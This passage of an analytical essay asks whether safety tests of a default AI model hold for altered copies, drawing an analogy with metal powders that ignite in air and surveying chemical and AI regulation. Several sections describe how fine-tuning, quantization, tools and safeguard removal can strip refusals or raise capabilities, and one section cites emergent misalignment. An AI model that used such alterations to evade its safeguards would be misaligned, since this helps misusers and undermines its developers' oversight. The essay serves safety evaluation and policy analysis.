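Filtering training data works less well for preventing bad behaviour than for keeping knowledge out of a model. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, while a model needs no particular facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request.

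### Willingness, usable knowledge and new knowledge

The difference between releasing an ability and adding one is therefore a matter of degree. Some alterations, such as removing the safeguards from the Llama models, change little except whether a model refuses requests.

Other alterations make stored knowledge usable. Teaching a base model to follow instructions does this, and so does most reinforcement learning, by making occasional successes reliable. Training that makes a one-in-a-million success routine releases the individual steps, but for anyone with a realistic budget it adds the ability to complete the task.

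Training a model on a stronger model's solutions can add knowledge, as can training it on papers about a subject that developers had filtered out of its earlier training data. A search tool supplies knowledge while it is connected.

Many alterations both release abilities and add them. OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss no longer refused requests, had been trained on biology tasks and could browse the web. A better test of the released model could have found abilities hidden by its refusals, but not facts that the altered version looked up online.

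## Whether the chemical finding supports the claim about AI

The flammability of iron powder did not affect the results of the experiments on models. Whether the iron example adds anything to those results depends on what makes an argument from analogy good or bad.

### What makes an analogy good

In an argument from analogy, someone observes that two things are alike in known ways and that one has a further feature, then concludes that the other has it too, or might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that, like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants. Philosophers call the better-known thing (here the Earth) the source, and the thing the conclusion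 is about (here the other planets) the target.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge arguments by analogy. If one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second has the same colour as a third, then the first and third also match. The same is true of line segments and their lengths. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this similarity that line segments of the same length do too.

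In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished the likenesses between the source and the target of an analogy from the connections within each. For example, the Earth and Mars are alike in having moons, and if having a moon helps a planet support life, that is a connection. For an analogy to support a conclusion about the target, Hesse required observable likenesses (a "material analogy"), a causal connection in the source between those likenesses and the feature being inferred, and no essential difference between source and target. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. But a fluid is conserved, and they found that heat is not, so the analogy failed by her standard.

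Her demand for observable likeness is probably too strict, since mathematicians use analogies between things nobody can observe. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy by shared relations, whether or not the things themselves are similar. The visible differences between metal and software therefore don't count against the analogy by themselves.

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. In the source, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. In one of his examples, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge this analogy, one checks whether the proof for rectangles uses anything that is missing in three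 dimensions.

Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal rule exists. Norton thinks each good analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both cases. For example, Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from the shadows he saw on it, and his inference rested on the fact that tall things block sunlight in the same way there as on Earth.

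With iron and AI laid out side by side, the weak point is easy to find.

| | Metal | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Form that passed the test | solid block | default deployment |
| Altered form | very fine powder | copy without safeguards, or with tools or further training |
| Why the hazard appears | oxidation heats each particle faster than the air cools it | the model stops refusing, or gains time, tools or knowledge |
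| Hazard | ignition in air | help with a weapon or a cyberattack |

Bartha's second condition is about the third row. Ignition depends on surface area, mass and heat loss, and a file of weights has nothing that corresponds to them, so the connection does not carry over at the level of mechanism.

A looser pattern does fit both columns. In each, an object could produce some effect, something prevents it, and an alteration removes the obstacle. But this pattern is vague enough to fit unrelated things too, such as a mousetrap.

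### Iron as evidence about AI

Someone might use the iron example as evidence that altered models are more hazardous. Bayes' theorem gives a way to check whether it is any. Let H be the hypothesis that some altered models are more hazardous than the tested form, and E the fact that fine iron powder ignites in air. Then

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Iron powder would burn just as well if every altered model were as harmless as the original. P(E | H) therefore equals P(E), so the fraction P(E | H)/P(E) is 1, and learning about iron does not change the probability of H.

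A broader hypothesis could connect the chemical finding to the claim about AI: things that pass a safety test in one form often fail it in another. This would cover models, but iron supports it only a little, because iron was chosen as an example that ignites. Someone arguing the opposite could have chosen quartz or gold, which don't catch fire in air however finely they are divided. Learning how often a change of form matters would require a fair sample of materials, and even that sample would not include software.

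The broader hypothesis also has a problem with the form of its argument, which Aristotle analysed as inferring a general rule from one example and then applying the rule to a new case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the example is no longer needed once the general rule is available. Suppose the rule is that removing an obstacle releases whatever it held back. To apply this rule to a model, somebody has to test whether the model has anything to release, and the result of that test would make the iron example unnecessary.

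Easwaran remarks in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* that analogies are weak arguments, which people mostly use when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for anything better. For altered models, there is better evidence than an analogy with powders. Even a model that nobody has altered yet is most naturally compared with earlier models trained in much the same way. If fine-tuning removed the refusals of last year's open-weight models, that is good reason to expect the same of the next one, because the cause is probably the same.

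As evidence about AI, then, the iron example is worth close to nothing.

### Iron as a counterexample

Iron refutes the rule "whatever is safe in one form is safe in every form", because a single exception is enough to refute a universal rule. Objections about mechanism don't apply here, since the exception doesn't have to resemble a language model. Objections about biased selection don't apply either, since a counterexample should be chosen because it breaks the rule.

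However, this shows very little. Iron is not an AI model, so it is not a counterexample to the narrower rule that any AI model that is safe in one form is safe in every form.

People can rely on the universal rule without stating it, even though hardly anyone would defend it if asked. For instance, a company may cite the developer's test results as evidence about a copy of the model that it has since fine-tuned. Its reasoning has the same form as "this block did not ignite, so this powder, which is the same metal, will not ignite either". That argument has a true premise and a false conclusion, so having this form does not make the company's argument good. The company needs a further premise about models, such as that its kind of fine-tuning does not affect refusals. It may well have one, and the question is then whether that premise is true.

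### Iron as a prompt to investigate

"Plausible" can mean "fairly probable" or "worth looking into", and many good analogies are meant to show only that a claim is plausible in the second, weaker sense. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, and Franklin wrote "Let the experiment be made" because he did not know whether they also attract lightning.

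Drug research works in a similar way. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine (also sold as Demerol), made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain like morphine. Tests on animals and eventually on people, which would have shown if he was wrong, confirmed that it did.

The iron example meets this standard reasonably well, provided it rests on the looser pattern and not on the physics of heat. It also suggests specific questions. BAM, the German testing institute, received its aluminium powder already coated. An evaluator who receives only the version of a model with safeguards is in the same position, and can ask the developer for another version.

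But a suggestion about what to test loses its value once people have tested it, as they have for many alterations. It is most useful now where experiments are scarce. For example, the studies of compressed models used small models, and their results may not hold for the largest ones.

An analogy can also send research in the wrong direction. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the spectra of the elements for the patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later provided the correct explanation, which was entirely different. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and warns of the risks of using them uncritically in law and regulation. With the iron analogy, the likely mistake would be to look for a single quantity that plays the same role in models' hazards as particle size does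 in metals' flammability.

### The four premises

**Some materials that are inert in bulk ignite in air when finely divided.** BAM's tests on iron and titanium are enough to establish this. The best objection is that the powder often isn't simply the solid metal in a finer form. In the classroom demonstration, the teacher makes the powder from an iron compound rather than by grinding iron, and commercial nanopowders differ in coating and history from any solid piece. But the heat still comes from iron combining with oxygen, which the iron in a block could also do, and grinding adds almost nothing to that heat. The objection is a good reason to describe a powder by more than the name of its metal, but it doesn't make the premise false.

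**A verdict on a material in one form may not hold for another form.** This would be trivial if every verdict specified the form, as "a solid block of iron does not ignite in air" does. But people classify and label substances, not just samples, and they expect the label to apply to the next delivery. The United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019), the handbook behind the international tests for dangerous goods, says its test results mainly reflect the intrinsic properties of a substance, although particle size, humidity and sometimes the quantity can affect them.

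Its worked examples include two lots of nickel–molybdenum catalyst granules, tested in an oven at 140 °C. A used lot heated itself to over 200 °C and counts as dangerous. A passivated lot reached 161 °C, within the permitted limit. Anyone who applied the passivated lot's result to the used lot would have missed a hazard. So the premise, though modest, is true and has some practical use.

**The comparison depends on an AI model being able to take several forms, as a substance can.** Iron is made of iron atoms whatever its form. It is much less clear what stays the same when a model is altered, and under Harding and Sharadin's strict definition, a fine-tuned model is not another form of the original.

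Even under their definition, the premise holds for changes to filters and tools, which leave the weights unchanged. For compression and fine-tuning, it holds only under the broader definition of "form", which covers anything made by altering the tested weights.

**Some altered forms are more hazardous than the form that evaluators tested.** One objection to this premise is that alterations mostly change what a model is willing to do and hardly change what it can do. A stronger version relies on the distinction between hazard and risk. Iron powder is just as hazardous in a jar of argon as it is in air, and opening the jar only raises the risk. If refusals are like the jar, removing them doesn't make a model more hazardous, because the hazard was already in the weights. The premise would then be false in exactly the cases where its evidence is strongest.

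One can accept this and still keep the conclusion. If hazard belongs to a configuration, so that a chatbot that reliably refuses is less hazardous than its unrestricted copy, then the premise is true and the chatbot's good result does not extend to the copy. If hazard belongs to the weights, then the chatbot was already hazardous and a test that found it harmless was wrong. The test missed a hazard in both cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss fits either reading, because its released version scored zero on the long questions about biological threats by refusing to answer them.

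On the first reading, experiments on models have established the premise. They support it best for changes in willingness, tools and computing time, and less well for abilities the original model lacked completely.

It follows from the last two premises that tests can miss hazards in altered models, but not that they always do. An altered model can be more hazardous even when the test missed nothing, because some tests measure a model's knowledge despite its refusals. Removing the safeguards from the Llama models, for example, barely changed their scores on multiple-choice questions about biology, so the original scores had measured their knowledge correctly. A test misses this kind of hazard when it counts a refusal as a lack of knowledge.

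Nothing in this last step used iron. One could delete the first two premises and the argument would be as strong as before.

### The oxide layer and refusal training

If any part of the chemistry has a real counterpart in AI, it is the oxide layer. Aluminium is highly reactive, and a coating a few nanometres thick keeps it from reacting further. Refusal training likewise leaves most of a model's knowledge in place and stops the model from using some of it. (In the smallest particles the coating also uses up a good part of the metal, so there it does remove some of the source.)

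The protection is also slight in both cases. According to the calculations, an oxide layer about one atom thick prevents aluminium from self-igniting at nearly any particle size. Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of a model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

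The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model. At each layer, they read off which word the model would produce if it had to answer at that point, and compared the tendency to refuse with the tendency to comply. In the fine-tuned model, the tendency to refuse still grew from layer to layer, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and became stronger, so the model complied. When they swapped internal activity between the models before and after fine-tuning, the final layer mattered most. They conclude that the fine-tuned model still has what it needs to recognise a harmful request, but that this no longer leads to a refusal.

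The two cases differ in what happens after the damage. If someone scratches an aluminium pan, the bare metal reacts at once with oxygen in the air, and a new coating forms over the scratch without anyone repairing it. The same reaction is dangerous if the piece of aluminium is too small to stay cool while the coating forms.

Lost refusals don't come back like this. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a copy that has stopped refusing will keep complying until then. The repair is fairly easy, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to fix it. Guo and colleagues found that training on a few safety examples restored the refusals, and that making the model begin its answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut unsafe answers by 50% without any training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes another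 deliberate repair, for models that lose refusals when fine-tuned for a particular field. It copies a pattern linked to refusal from the original model's weights into the fine-tuned model's weights.

Further training may even push the other way. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model under further training tends to drift back towards what it learned in pre-training. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring stretches more. In their account the size of a dataset plays the role of the spring's stiffness, which gives roughly

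N₁ × Δ₁ = N₂ × Δ₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the pre-training data and the safety data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how much worse the model fits each of them after being disturbed. If the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger (an invented figure), the fit to the safety data would worsen 10,000 times as much. The derivation uses strong simplifications, such as datasets that are independent of each other, so the exact ratio means little. The general tendency also appeared in their experiments, and it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

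Safety training also differs from an oxide layer on metal, which slows further reaction more as it thickens. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this theory, describes how models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones.

Not all harmless training has this effect. The control copies that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned on good answers showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Still, the comparison with oxide is misleading if it suggests that a model recovers when left alone. A metal powder stays pyrophoric only if somebody protects it from air until it is used, while a model that has stopped refusing stays that way without any intervention. This difference weakens the analogy and makes the concern about altered models more serious.

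### Materials that are dangerous only in a large pile

A large class of materials is safe in small samples but not in large ones. The United Nations manual calls them self-heating substances, and they ignite only in quantities of kilograms and after hours or days. The altered form is therefore not always the more dangerous one, although the iron example makes it look that way.

The test for pyrophoric solids uses one or two millilitres of powder, poured from about a metre up. A self-heating substance would pass it easily. The test for self-heating substances uses wire-mesh cubes with sides of 25 and 100 millimetres, which hang in a hot oven for up to 24 hours. The result is positive if the sample ignites or gets 60 °C hotter than the oven. One example is a nickel catalyst mixed with white oil. In an oven at 140 °C, the small cube never got hotter than the oven, but the large cube, which differed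 only in holding more of the same grains, exceeded 200 °C.

Even the larger test cube holds only one litre, so the heat of the oven has to make up for the small sample. The manual's benchmark is charcoal, which ignites by itself at 50 °C in a cube of 27 cubic metres. That cube is 3 metres wide, 30 times as wide as the test cube. As in the uranium heaps, the warming grows with the square of the width, so each cubic centimetre of the test cube has to release heat about 900 times as fast to warm the centre as much. It can release heat that fast at 140 °C instead of 50 °C.

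Dividing a pile of these materials makes it safer. Some substances that fail the test at 140 °C but pass it at 120 °C are exempt from classification if they are shipped in packages of no more than 3 cubic metres.

So the fact that hazard depends on form doesn't show whether changing the form will raise or lower it, for materials or for AI models. A 4-bit copy of one Llama model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, and filtering dangerous biology out of the training data made models less hazardous with little loss of their other abilities. Someone who knew only that forms differ in hazard could not rule out that the tested form was the most hazardous.

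They would have some reason to doubt it, though. If a model has ten possible forms and the evaluator knows nothing about which is worst, the chance that the evaluator tested the worst one is 1 in 10. Even if another form is worse, the difference could be tiny. But developers don't choose the form at random. If they test only the product with all its safeguards, they have probably tested one of the least hazardous forms.

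The piles also suggest a better comparison for one kind of alteration, a change in computing budget. The budget is a bit like the size of the cube, since a model may fail a task in a short run but solve it in a longer one, as with the hacking tasks that models solved only with 50 million tokens. As with the cubes, testers have to try more than one budget to see whether it matters, and for some tasks a larger one makes no difference.

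### Where the comparison fails

An analogy can be useful even where it fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that many of them don't depend on the two being closely alike. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI, for instance, is also useful. Likewise, some differences between iron and AI weaken the claim about AI, while others give more reason to worry about altered models than the comparison with iron does.

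Particle size is a single measurable number. Coating and clumping also matter, but a laboratory that has tested a metal at 3 and 45 micrometres can make a sensible guess about 20. Alterations to a model have no such order, so nobody can say whether adding a search tool lies between improving the prompt and fine-tuning. Some single alterations do have a scale. For example, success on hacking tasks rises quite regularly with the computing budget. Others only seem to have one, since three ways of storing weights at about 4 bits affected refusals very differently. The lack of a common order weakens the argument from analogy, because it removes much of what made the iron example instructive. It also strengthens the concern about safety tests, because an evaluator can't cover the range of alterations by testing its two ends.

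Physics can also predict roughly the particle size at which the danger begins. The two calculated size limits for bare aluminium differ by a factor of about two, which is rather good for a calculation based on heats of reaction and energy barriers. No comparable theory predicts from a model's weights how much fine-tuning would make it dangerous. The nineteenth-century logician William Stanley Jevons, whom Norton quotes, advised never to "rest satisfied with mere analogy" and to look for the general laws behind it. Such laws are partly known for powders, and they are the reason to trust that a new metal will behave somewhat like iron. Without such laws, the inference from iron to AI is weaker still. Their absence also makes tests more necessary, since no calculation can replace them.

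Iron powder can catch fire on its own, but most misuse of AI requires a person who wants to do harm and has the means. This weakens the claim and makes "pyrophoric" the wrong word for most altered models. They are more like BAM's copper nanopowder, which did nothing in air until someone lit it, and then smouldered. In some cases, though, the user or the company has no bad intention. A model with emergent misalignment can give a harmful answer to a harmless question, and a company can remove a model's refusals by accident and never find out. Even then, somebody still has to act on the answer.

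Fine dust in a factory is usually an unwanted by-product. Flare makers are unusual in wanting the powder to ignite, and anyone planning an attack with an AI model would similarly want a dangerous version of it. If only one alteration in a thousand made a model dangerous, random tinkering would seldom produce it, but someone looking for it could try many alterations or use one that someone else has found. How hard the hazardous forms are to find therefore matters more than how common they are. This strengthens the concern a good deal, at least for models whose weights are public.

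Copying makes the difference larger. A gram of iron powder burns once, and the next gram costs as much to make. After one person has altered a model, the file costs almost nothing to duplicate, and other people can use it without knowing how it was made. Hatz notes a similar gap in the nuclear comparison, which has no direct parallel to the release of trained weights. Copying raises the risk but not the hazard, so it does not support the premise about altered forms. It is still a strong reason to find out whether that premise is true of a model before its developer releases the weights.

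Easy copying also helps evaluators, so the comparison with powders makes testing AI look harder than it is. Two laboratories that buy "50 nanometre iron" may receive powders that behave differently, as seems to have happened with iron at BAM and elsewhere, whereas evaluators with the same weights file have exactly the same model. They can alter a hundred copies in different ways, keep the original intact, and give another group the exact version that produced a worrying result.

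## Which form must be tested: rules for chemicals and for AI models

A metal supplier can't test every powder that someone might grind from its blocks, and an AI developer can't test every altered copy of its model, so someone has to decide which forms to test. Chemical regulators have had a written rule about this for about 25 years, while the rules for AI are new and mostly leave the choice to the developer.

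### Test what you sell

The United Nations rule for solids requires the laboratory to test a solid "as presented", meaning in the physical form the supplier provides. If the supplier later wants to sell or ship the same chemical in a different form that is likely to change the result materially, the laboratory must test that form too.

A United Nations (2001) text on explosives for the international classification system already included this rule. The European version, on reachonline.eu, includes it with the five-minute test for pyrophoric solids. In the United States, *Appendix B to §1910.1200*, from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, applies it to explosives and flammable solids. The American wording is a little stricter because it requires the classification of the new form to be based on tests of that form.

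A company that sells only iron blocks therefore doesn't have to test iron powder. If it starts selling powder, it can't copy the block's result onto the new label. This rule makes premise 2 of the argument from iron a legal duty.

The rule has two gaps. It applies when someone supplies or transports the new form, so it doesn't obviously cover a workshop that makes fine dust by accident while cutting metal. It also requires a second test only if someone decides, before seeing any result, that the new form is likely to behave differently.

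### The British paper of 1997

The rule closely follows *Testing Conditions for Solids* (1997), a proposal that the United Kingdom's expert sent to a UN committee. Governments were then merging their separate systems for labelling chemicals into one. A basic idea of the new system was to classify substances by their intrinsic properties. The expert wrote that this idea is "not helpful" for solids, because a solid's test results can vary with its particle size, crystal form and density, so one solid might need several classifications.

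The paper describes a range of behaviour that later measurements on metals confirmed. Lumps or coarse powder may not burn, finer powder may burn fast enough to count as a flammable solid, and very fine powder may be pyrophoric. But nobody can predict whether a particular material will behave this way, or at what sizes it will change. An educated guess is often good enough, and the thresholds won't be sharp, but where an exact threshold matters, someone has to test for it.

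This makes the second gap in the rule more serious. The duty to retest depends on a prediction, and the duty's proposer thought such predictions work mainly for very small or very large changes of form.

Several classifications for one substance might have sounded like a radical idea, but the expert pointed out that regulators were already using them:

| Substance | How the rules of the time divided it |
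|---|---|
| Aluminium powder | separate European entries for "pyrophoric" and "stabilised" powder |
| Titanium | dry powder listed as liable to ignite spontaneously, sponge granules as a flammable solid |
| Wetted titanium powder | one entry with two size limits, 53 micrometres for powder made mechanically and 840 for powder made chemically |
| Ammonium perchlorate | an explosive or an oxidiser, depending on particle size and test results |

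The third row best shows why a single number may not be enough to describe a form. The size limit for chemically made titanium is 16 times the limit for mechanically made titanium, so the regulators evidently thought that how a powder was made mattered as well as how fine it was.

The expert proposed that a substance's technical name include its form whenever the form affects the classification. Test results would then be reported with their conditions, unlike many published claims about AI models.

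The paper also warned that if regulators adopted the scheme, they would need clear guidance so that nobody demanded a test of every possible form. It said that a company that could foresee a material changing form significantly during its life should deal with the hazard by calculation or inference, and run further tests only in exceptional cases.

### Why oxidisers were an exception

An oxidising solid helps other materials burn, usually by giving off oxygen. One example is ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which manufacturers sell as small beads called prills. The expert wanted laboratories to depart from the main rule for oxidising solids and grind the sample first.

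The standard test mixes the solid with cellulose and measures how fast a small pile burns. Prills are beads too coarse to mix well with the cellulose or be heated properly by such a small fire, so prilled ammonium nitrate passes even though regulators already class it as an oxidiser. A warehouse fire would supply enough heat to break down the same beads and release their oxygen. The proposal was to grind the sample to the particle size of potassium bromate, the reference material, so that the test compared materials of similar particle size. Laboratories could skip this for solids that are hard to grind, such as waxy ones that need special cold-milling equipment.

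So the laboratory learns about a product by testing a finer form that nobody sells. The finer sample makes up for the small scale of the test. I think this is the most useful precedent in the chemical rules for testing AI. An evaluator usually has a few hours and a fixed budget for each task, while an attacker may have months. Removing a model's refusals before the test, or giving it better tools than most users have, can partly make up for that difference, even if it seems unfair to the product.

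### Forms in European law

The European Union's main law on classifying chemicals, *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008), requires companies to test a substance in the forms in which they sell it "and in which it can reasonably be expected to be used". They must consider the same forms when they evaluate data they already have.

The law requires a company to test for physical hazards, such as ignition in air, unless it already has adequate information. The company may run new tests for health hazards only after exhausting the other ways of getting the information, partly to spare animals. If reliable information shows that a substance is more or less dangerous in practice than its fire tests suggested, the company has to take that into account.

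Customers may reuse a supplier's classification as long as they don't change the composition. This rule alone would let someone who grinds a metal into powder keep the solid block's classification, because grinding doesn't change the composition. The duty to test new forms prevents this, at least when the powder goes on sale.

In 2019 the European Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint, medicines and toys, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The classification covered only powders in which at least 1% of the material is particles of 10 micrometres or less. Manufacturers and other companies sued, and the dispute tested how far a classification may depend on a material's form.

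The EU's General Court sided with the companies in 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) summarises the two reasons. One was that the Commission's scientific advisers made an error about clumping when they judged whether a key animal study had overloaded the lungs. They used the density of single particles, but clumps of particles are less dense, so the same mass takes up more room in the lungs.

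The court's other, more fundamental reason was that the hazard was not intrinsic to the substance. Under the law, a substance counts as carcinogenic only if it has the intrinsic property of causing cancer, which the court took to mean a property the substance has "in and of itself". The hazard here arose only from particles of a certain size and form, in quantities that overloaded the lungs.

Applied broadly, that reasoning would undermine every classification of a metal powder. The court avoided this by distinguishing cases where form matters but a property specific to the substance is still decisive. Pyrophoric iron would presumably be such a case, because the heat comes from iron's own reaction with oxygen, and gold dust of the same size would not ignite. Similarly, a model whose dangerous knowledge was already in its weights differs from one that learned it from someone's fine-tuning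 data.

France and the Commission appealed and lost in August 2025. The higher court based its decision on the advisers' failure to consider all the relevant factors in the animal study. It found no need to examine the arguments about intrinsic properties (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). The EU's highest court has therefore not yet decided whether a hazard that depends on form can be intrinsic.

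### The debate of 2023

While the appeal was pending, EU governments were revising the law, and Belgium raised the question of forms. The Swedish Presidency's *Discussion paper on the question of classification of forms* (2023) offered the other governments a choice between writing the existing practice into the law and leaving the matter alone.

The final text follows the Swedish draft almost word for word. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024), a company may classify specific forms of a substance separately "if scientifically justified". A classification set by the EU applies to every form unless the official entry limits it to particular ones, in which case companies must classify the remaining forms themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) later postponed several other parts of the revision, mainly those about labels and advertising,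 but the rules on forms already apply.

In general, a chemical's classification covers all its forms, and anyone who wants to treat one form differently needs scientific evidence. Under the same rule for AI, a hazard found in any version of a model would count against every version until the developer showed that a particular one was safer. Developers could often show this for a chatbot behind well-tested filters, but a different product name would not be enough.

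### Nanoforms and sets

REACH, a separate EU law, requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) added rules for nanoforms. These rules have applied since 2020. A nanoform is a form of a substance in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

Counting particles by number makes the definition of a nanoform broad. Suppose half the particles in a powder are 50 nanometres across and the other half are 5 micrometres across. Each larger particle is 100 times as wide as a smaller one, and so a million times as heavy. The powder is a nanoform even though nanoparticles make up only about a millionth of its mass.

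One substance can have many nanoforms, which differ in size, shape, surface area or surface treatment. The company's safety assessment must address every nanoform its registration covers, but the company doesn't have to test each one. It may group similar nanoforms into a set if it states the set's boundaries and justifies the claim that variation within them doesn't affect the assessment. Similar molecular structure alone doesn't justify the grouping, and a nanoform can belong to only one set.

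Grouping similar forms into sets is a workable way to avoid testing every form. It requires measurable quantities to define the boundaries of each set. A company can define a set as all uncoated spheres between 40 and 60 nanometres, but nobody knows how to define the set of all fine-tunes that behave like a given one.

The Commission also considered that customers can turn a nanoform into another form by using it. Customers should report such uses to their supplier, who can then include them in the assessment. Otherwise, customers should cover the use in their own safety report.

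### What AI developers test

AI developers describe their tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. The 2026 cards from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show that developers already treat one model as having several forms.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and computer security. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. This resembles the separate European entries for reactive and stabilised aluminium powder. The card covers both configurations, and Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most capable model it has trained.

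Anthropic also measured how its website's system prompt affected the later Mythos 5.1. The prompt's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The model therefore handles these requests somewhat less well for customers who use it without that prompt. In its test of automated influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

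OpenAI has given outside testers similar variants. SecureBio, for example, examined a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. OpenAI went furthest with its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. A developer learns more from such fine-tuning than from testing a helpful-only version, because fine-tuning can add skills as well as remove refusals.

Developers also infer the risk of one model from tests of another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases its case partly on the new model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself pursues aims its developer didn't intend). Anthropic adds that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties of this kind. The inference is reasonable and saves a lot of testing, but a model can be weaker overall and still stronger at one dangerous task.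 The nanoform rules require a written justification for this kind of inference.

### Margins and retesting

A safety margin allows for the chance that a model is more capable than its tests suggest, or soon will be. The clearest numerical margin is in the September 2023 first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It aimed to set its warning level a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous.

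The two numbers fit together. Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, so the warning level is D/6. A model that just avoids the warning at one test can have grown by a factor of four by the next, which gives

4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67 D

and the developer still has time to react. With a warning level only a factor of three below D, the same model could reach 1.33 D between two tests.

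Better prompts or tools for a finished model can use up this margin. Davidson and colleagues estimate that most such improvements are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If one new technique is worth a factor of five, it brings a model just under the warning level to 0.83 D without further training, and to 3.3 D when combined with the fourfold growth. Anthropic planned for some of this by also testing every three months to keep up with progress in fine-tuning and tools. The next major version of its policy, in October 2024, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of such improvements.

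Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of a Claude system card. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, the company must discuss how the model affects the previous report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes a procedure for outside review of these reports.

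The change is reasonable because effective compute is a crude measure of danger. But as with "likely to materially alter" the result in the chemical rule, somebody has to judge whether a model is "significantly more capable" before running the full set of tests. This trigger also applies to new models, while much of the worry about altered models is about old ones that somebody else has changed.

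### Laws on altered models

Company policies of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Like those policies, the two state laws largely let the developer decide what to test.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Each developer's framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law doesn't prescribe a test for a copy that has been fine-tuned or had its refusals removed.

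California's law has no separate rule for distilled models. A distilled model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the definition, however much it has learned from its teacher. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought much of the act closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

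Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor could in principle ask which versions of a model the developer tested, but how much that achieves will probably depend on whether the developer had committed to testing any altered versions.

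The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Signatories agree to match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to set a safety margin for each serious risk. The margin has to allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, for tests that didn't bring out everything the model can do, and for people getting around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Signatories also have to update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. These are nearly the same alterations that changed test results in the experiments.

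The Code binds the original developer. For anyone else who modifies the model, the EU's threshold of a third of the original training compute applies. When someone trains all of a model's weights, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens (an invented but realistic figure), the threshold is about 5 trillion. O'Brien and colleagues needed at most 300 million tokens for their attacks on filtered models, about 1/17,000 of that threshold, and removing refusals often takes far less.

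A compute threshold of this kind spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, presumably by design, but hardly any of the alterations known to make models more hazardous would reach it. Under the nanoform rules, by contrast, a customer whose use creates a new form is expected to tell the supplier or assess the use, however little grinding the use involves.

### 3,600 configurations

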